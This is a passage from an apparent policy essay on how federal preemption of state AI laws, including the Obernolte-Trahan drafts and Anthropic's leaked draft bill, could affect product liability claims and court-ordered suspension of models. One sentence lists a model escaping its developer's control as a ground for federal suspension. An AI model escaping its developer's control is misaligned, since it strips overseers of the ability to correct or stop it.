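Congress could also change who pays by overriding state law, under which most American injury claims arise. The effect would depend heavily on the wording. A critique of an earlier override proposal, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that courts treat product liability claims as a form of regulation. A ban on states "regulating" AI could therefore leave people without a claim even after serious injury.

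Recent proposals are narrower. According to ArcaMax, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Ordinary product liability law covers products in general, so it should survive that wording. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, nevertheless found the override so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The draft would also have protected the independent auditors of AI models from liability, according to IAPP. An auditor that carelessly passed a dangerous model would then risk little besides its reputation. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan's *US HB9925*). Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes pausing certain new state AI laws for three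 years while expressly leaving common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims, in force.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its risk thresholds do not free companies from liability. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his full statement and considers the draft's federal standard too weak to justify any override. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording, and nobody has introduced the draft in Congress.

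If Cimino's description is accurate, the pedestrian or patient could still sue for damages. The draft would instead restrict a court's power to stop the use of a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal government could ask for a suspension only over an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model that regularly causes dosing errors would not meet these conditions for suspension, however many products contain it.

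The override could still affect injury claims indirectly. A patient trying to prove that a provider knew about a fault could use an incident report that state law required the provider to file. If federal law replaced that requirement with one limited to catastrophes, the patient could still sue but might have less evidence.
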